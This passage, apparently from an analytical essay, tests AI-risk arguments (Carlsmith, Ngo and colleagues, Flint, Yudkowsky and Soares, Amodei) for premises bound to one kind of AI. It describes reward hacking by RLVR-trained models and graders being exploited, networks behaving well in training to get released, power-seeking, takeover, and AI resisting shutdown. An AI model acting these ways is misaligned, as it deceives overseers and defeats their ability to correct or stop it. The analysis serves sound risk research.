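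| People reassured by chat models, 2023 | Substitution | An AI will exploit a flawed measure of success | Models trained with RLVR did so in 2025 and 2026, although they could read the instructions | False alarm |

Some of these scores are debatable. Byrnes warned that more RLVR could overturn his estimate, but his hit is provisional because nobody has measured how much RLVR contributed to the proofs of 2026. Turner's miss differs a little from the others because language models already existed in 2022, so he could have tried his argument on one.

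The false alarm is the least certain score. GPT-4 made many people doubt the old stories about literal-minded machines, but it is hard to find an author who explicitly dismissed specification gaming. The mistake still shows that "a language model" is too broad a substitute for the boat-racing agent. It covers both the chat models of 2023 and the reasoning models of 2026, so a reader gets one answer for two kinds of training. The four kinds in the procedure therefore differ in how they learned and how people use them, even where they share a name or an architecture.

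In all three misses, people overlooked a dependent premise in their own argument while exposing a weakness in someone else's. Both hits from before 2025 came from people examining someone else's argument. This pattern is the best reason in the table for giving an argument to an outside reader, though Byrnes shows that careful authors can sometimes find these premises themselves.

Seven hand-picked cases can't give an error rate. They are in the table because people remember them, and people remember striking successes and failures better than premises that a critic examined and correctly accepted. The table also includes only some of what each critic said. Garfinkel doubted three features of the classic scenario, and only his doubt about learning preferences appears here. A critic who doubts every premise will be right about plenty of them, so a fair count would have to include all the doubts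 that weren't borne out.

The hits also don't prove that the tests produced the insights. Garfinkel might have noticed the problem just because he knew how people were training AI in 2018, and a knowledgeable person might do as well without any procedure.

Researchers could test the procedure by scoring predictions made in advance. They could draw a random sample from the 209 conclusions about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues collected, and ask several people to use the procedure to mark the premises they expect to fail, giving a signpost and a date for each. A second group with similar knowledge would do the same without the procedure. After the dates had passed, volunteers who didn't know which group had made each prediction could judge them, much as volunteers once judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2009.

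## Restatements meant to hold for any architecture, 2020–2026

Even if an argument has a paradigm-bound premise, there may be a way to reach its conclusion without that premise. Since 2020, several writers who worry about misalignment have looked for one. The substitution test can show how far they succeeded.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to state the argument without using "utility function maximization" or assuming a sudden jump in capability. He thought his analysis was closest to one the researcher Richard Ngo published in 2020. In response to the charge that the reasons for concern had drifted, he acknowledged some drift but thought the main idea had hardly changed: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reasons to disempower people.

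Joseph Carlsmith used the term APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", to describe AIs with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough for them to predict what they could do with power over people.

Carlsmith then gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

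| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
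| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He made these estimates in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised the overall probability to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also pointed out that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The list is more useful than the overall probability because a reader who disagrees with one number can change it and keep the rest.

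Most of the premises pass the substitution test because they concern what a system can do, not how it was built. A chat model that writes plans for other people to carry out is not an APS system, but a language-model agent trained with a lot of RLVR comes much closer.

Premise 3 still depends on the paradigm. Carlsmith expected the problem to be especially hard in something like current machine learning, where developers search for systems that score well but "whose objectives one does not directly control or understand". That describes trained networks but not a hand-written planner, so his 40 per cent has to be an average over the ways people might build APS systems. Suppose he had put the premise at 50 per cent for systems like today's and 10 per cent for all others, and had given today's methods a 75 per cent chance of still being in use. The average would be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 =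 0.4. If he then became 95 per cent sure that today's methods would last, without learning anything new about alignment, his estimate for premise 3 would rise to 48 per cent and the total from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent.

Thorstad objects that the word "misaligned" makes it easy to miss a large step in arguments of this kind. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. Carlsmith avoids part of this objection because premise 3 is only about seeking power. The rest applies to premise 5, which requires the harm to grow from the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas to the permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith thought this step would probably not happen.

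### A version for deep learning

By contrast, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, stated which paradigm they assumed. They complained that most earlier writing used abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, and had little connection to modern machine learning. They assumed that developers would pretrain one large network and refine it with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks. For simplicity, they also assumed that training would end before deployment.

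Their argument has three stages. In the first, the network learns to exploit its raters' mistakes. This had already happened in a small way when a simulated claw, rated by people on how well it grabbed a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to grab it. A network that knows how its developers train and check it could limit its cheating to cases where it expects nobody to notice. In a later revision, the researchers reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of test questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

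In the second stage, the network acquires goals, meaning that it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. The researchers expect it to learn whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward. A bad goal could correlate with reward if raters make the same mistake on many tasks, if the network fixes on the rating process itself, or if most tasks happen to require something else, such as acquiring resources. In the third stage, a network with far-reaching goals seeks power to achieve them, and behaves well in training because this protects its goals and gets it released.

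Ngo and his co-authors cite InstructGPT as evidence that goals can extend beyond training. OpenAI trained it to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French. This supports their claim, but the goal that extended was the one its developers wanted, so the example supports optimism about alignment about as much as pessimism.

The argument doesn't apply to a hand-written planner, and Ngo and colleagues never said it did. RLVR is a more interesting substitute. When a program checks the answers, the network can't earn reward by fooling a human rater, so the first stage fails as written. That stage can be rebuilt around flaws in the checking program, like those GPT-5 exploited in the train puzzles. Because Ngo and colleagues were specific, researchers could check parts of their argument within a few years. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 and its grader are good evidence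 for the first stage, but much weaker evidence for the third.

### A version without goals or agents

The researcher Alex Flint went furthest in removing premises. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) doesn't assume that AI will be an agent, have goals or improve suddenly. Flint's argument has four steps:

1. Every powerful system so far, from courts to search engines, needs people as working parts. We may soon build powerful systems that don't, which is a good reason to pay attention to AI.
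2. People will use these systems for their own purposes and keep improving them, so human power will grow within years or decades. In the past, growth in human power has increased existential risk.
3. AI is spreading about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would make it spread. This suggests that nobody has coordinated on a safer pace.
4. It would take a very strong argument to show that nothing can be done, and nobody has one.

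The argument easily passes the substitution test, since it holds for planners, trained networks, software copies of human brains, and gradually automated factories and government offices. But it passes partly because it is no longer about misalignment. All four steps could be true in a world where every AI perfectly obeyed its owner. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen similarly located the main danger in the power that superintelligence would give, and concluded that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Neither version gives evidence about whether AI will pursue ends of its own.

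Flint's second step also relies on history, so it needs a counterfactual check. Flint sets AI aside to avoid arguing in a circle, and much of the remaining increase in existential risk came from nuclear weapons. If physics had not allowed a nuclear chain reaction, people would be almost as powerful today, but the trend would look much weaker. This doesn't refute the step, since a new kind of power could easily raise existential risk as nuclear weapons did. However, ten thousand years of history provide fewer independent cases than the length of the record suggests.

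### Steering and strange drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on goals but tried not to assume a particular design. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, they define superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about chosen outcomes by any mechanism.

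Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructed their main argument from three premises:

1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
2. The world that such an AI most wants is one that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it most wants.

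Premise 3 is about ability, so it applies to any design. Premise 1 is about training and doesn't cover a planner whose programmers can read its goal, or a future AI whose developers have learned to choose its motives. The book's title is therefore broader than this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that nobody knows how to choose a powerful AI's motives, but that reflects the state of engineering in 2025 and could change.

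Carlsmith also considered a more general version, which replaces "strange drives" with "motives that aren't exactly right". This covers nearly every AI anyone might build, and also people, since no two have exactly the same values. Premise 2 then implies that a world made entirely to one person's taste could be worthless to another. Carlsmith accepted that this might be true under extreme optimization, but wanted a more rigorous argument for it. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on near misses, because current methods will miss by much more.

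A strange drive is dangerous only if it gives the AI a reason to take over. The book argues that among a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so that the AI can always use more matter and energy. If each drive independently has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one of *n* drives is open-ended is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 drives and 92 per cent for 50. The argument therefore depends on the AI having many drives, which an AI that cared only about reward would not have.

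An AI's other motives may outweigh even an open-ended drive. Carlsmith thinks the book treats taking over the world as having almost no downside for an AI, so the slightest reason to do it is enough. An AI might instead refuse certain actions, or fear what would happen if it failed. He wants developers to aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects attempts to seize control, just as an honest person rejects a lie without calculating how many other lies it would prevent.

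Such motives may not have to be very human. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they usually recognize a cat in a new photograph. It would be a much harsher test of a classifier's concept of a cat to find the image it rates as the most cat-like of all possible images. Carlsmith thinks rejecting a takeover is more like recognizing cats, while shaping the whole future is more like searching for that image. An AI motivated by a concept slightly different from honesty could therefore still be safe, although it would be harder to predict.

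Carlsmith admitted two serious difficulties. An AI trying hard to achieve something may find a harmful method that its rules don't quite forbid, and its rules may carry too little weight when the gain is large. A reader added that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape. Carlsmith's reassurance also depends on the paradigm, since he bases much of it on how well current models handle new situations. He never presented it as a guarantee, and he called the prospect of relying on strange superintelligent minds "extremely scary". He also disclosed that he was about to start work at Anthropic.

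Other reviewers looked for the book's unstated assumptions. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found that it assumes nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals. She noted that companies are trying to build AI that acts independently, which makes the assumption matter less for predicting what they will do. It still matters for deciding what they could safely build instead. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* adds that the book's confidence makes more sense if AI becomes superhuman within days than if it takes ten years, because over ten years people could build defences with the help of AI only slightly smarter than themselves.

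One reassuring reply, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, failed the substitution test almost at once. It argued that language models predict but do not steer, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are readable software written by engineers. This describes early agents fairly well, in which ordinary software repeatedly prompted a chat model, but it poorly describes models trained by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks, because much of their planning happens inside the trained network.

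### Amodei's charge and the replies

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the complaint about hidden premises to a much larger audience in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejected both the view that AI can't become dangerous because developers train it to obey and the view that it inevitably will. He described the pessimists as arguing that developers train an AI on many different tasks, that the AI learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and that it then applies this lesson to the real world, at humanity's expense.

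Amodei called this a vague argument that "masks many hidden assumptions" and that people mistake for proof. The most important assumption, he wrote, is that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a cleanly consequentialist way. He cited his company's research on personas as evidence that models are much more complicated. He added that post-training can teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

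Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a straw man. He quoted Yudkowsky, who said that writers had described a superintelligence with a single goal just because it is easier to explain, and that the number of things it wants "bears zero relevance to anything". A small example supports Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose a maximizer has 1,000 grams of steel, each paperclip or staple takes one gram, and it values paperclips at 2 points and staples at 3. It will use all the steel to make staples, just as it would use all the steel to make paperclips if it valued only paperclips.

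The number of goals does matter earlier in the argument, where the book uses the variety of an AI's drives to show that one of them is probably open-ended. The content of the goals matters too. If the maximizer also lost 10,000 points for taking steel without permission, it would leave other people's steel alone unless it could get around the rule. The example answers only half of Amodei's charge, because it still assumes an AI that adds up scores and picks the highest total, which is the clean consequentialism he doubts.

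Mowshowitz replied that consequentialism isn't necessary either, since an AI that tried to be virtuous or to follow rules would also find it good to become more powerful. That is true of some power, but a virtuous person may want a promotion without wanting to rule the world, and an AI might regard seizing control as a vice. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity, as people do when they master a field. But people who master a field can remain just as complex outside it, as a chess champion who plays with ruthless efficiency might.

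Amodei was not quite fair to call the assumption hidden, because Omohundro had openly argued for it on coherence grounds and Byrnes still defends it as a conclusion about how future AI will work. The assumption is hidden only when people repeat the prediction without giving the reasons for it.

Amodei's objection also depends on a paradigm. He defines "powerful AI" as something that will probably resemble today's language models but might have a different architecture or training. But an agent trained only on reward wouldn't have the personas his objection relies on. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the classic argument describes current language models badly.

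Amodei accepted a weaker version of the pessimists' case. In his version, AI models develop many kinds of unwanted behaviour, some of which will be persistent and focused, and some destructive. A model might copy rebellious machines from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by killing everyone else. He concluded that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together create existential danger, however the behaviour arises.

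Those four properties could belong to any kind of AI, so this version passes the substitution test, although his examples mostly come from models trained on large amounts of text. However, it shows only that misalignment could happen. If 10 per cent of a model's unwanted behaviours are persistent and 1 per cent are destructive, anywhere from zero to 1 per cent could be both. Mowshowitz found the claim "extremely modest and obvious" because it establishes only a possibility. Amodei considers the risk real, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable.

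### How much one paradigm can tell us

An argument limited to one paradigm can still help somebody estimate the total risk. Let *C* be a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and let *w*ₖ be the probability that the first AI powerful enough to cause one belongs to paradigm *k*. If the list of paradigms is complete and they don't overlap, then

P(*C*) = Σ *w*ₖ × P(*C* | *k*).

Suppose a convincing argument shows that the risk is 0.5 for language models trained with a lot of RLVR, and we think there is a 0.4 chance that the first such AI will be one of these. They contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the total risk. The other paradigms have a combined probability of 0.6, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6. From this argument, we can conclude only that the total risk is between 0.2 and 0.8.

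The width of this range is 1 − *w*, however good the argument is. An optimist who proves that the same models carry a risk of only 0.01 has shown that the total risk is between 0.004 and 0.604. That is an important result about those models, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Either side may narrow the range more by making an argument about another likely paradigm than by improving its argument about the first.

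Almost every leading AI in 2026 is a language model, but someone who agrees with Byrnes that superintelligence needs a different kind of learning should still give language models a low weight, because the weights don't represent current market share. Two people who accept all the same arguments about particular systems can therefore still disagree widely about the total.

The restatements that cover more kinds of AI are less specific about misalignment, though covering every paradigm at once does seem to avoid paradigm-bound assumptions. Flint's covers the most kinds and doesn't mention misalignment. Amodei's discusses misalignment but gives no probability. Ngo and colleagues reached more specific conclusions by leaving out most kinds of AI.

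### Three ways to repair a premise

For example, if the premise "advanced AI will resist being switched off" turns out to be true only of a planner with a fixed goal, there are at least three ways to repair it.

Writers can weaken the claim to "some advanced AI could resist being switched off". This is very likely to stay true when the technology changes, and it is enough to justify testing for resistance. It does not show that resistance is likely, or justify a government ban on a technology that might bring great benefits. It is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with any number of obedient machines. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offered too little evidence for a much stronger claim. The three run an AI company and so have an interest in the matter, but a strong claim does need evidence that could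 have turned out differently.

Another repair makes the premise conditional on a measurable property. For example, "an AI that disables its off switch in more than 1 per cent of realistic tests will sometimes do so in use" applies equally to a planner and a language model. Carlsmith's APS properties work in a similar way, although nobody has a precise test for them. The repaired argument covers only systems with the property, so its defender has to show separately that people will build and use such systems. The measurement can also fail if the system recognizes the test, and passing the test doesn't prove that a system is safe.

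The remaining choice is to argue by cases. A fixed-goal planner might resist shutdown because it would prevent the planner from reaching its goal. An agent trained on reward might resist because staying on earned it more reward. A language model might be acting out a character who fears death. Byrnes argues this way when he claims that superintelligence will be ruthless whether it comes from language models or from a new paradigm. This approach keeps the conclusion strong, but each case needs its own evidence, and the conclusion holds in full only if the list of cases is complete. Suppose three cases have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the risks in them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Together they contribute 0.31, and the remaining 0.1 probability belongs to kinds of AI that nobody has thought of, so the total risk is between 0.31 and 0.41. Systems that combine two paradigms are also hard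 to cover because they may not behave like either.

The choice depends on how the conclusion will be used. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should prefer the measurable condition, because it can test the model. A government planning for the next twenty years can't test machines that don't exist yet, so it needs the cases, including one for the unknown. The weak premise is enough for anyone deciding whether to investigate at all.

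Optimists face the same choice. They could weaken "AI will do what its developers mean" to "some AI can do what its developers mean", which is well supported but doesn't rule out disaster. They could limit the claim to models that behave equally well whether or not they expect anyone to check. Or they could argue separately for chat models, for agents trained with a lot of RLVR, and for whatever replaces them. The evidence is currently good for chat models, mixed for the agents, and almost nonexistent for their successors.
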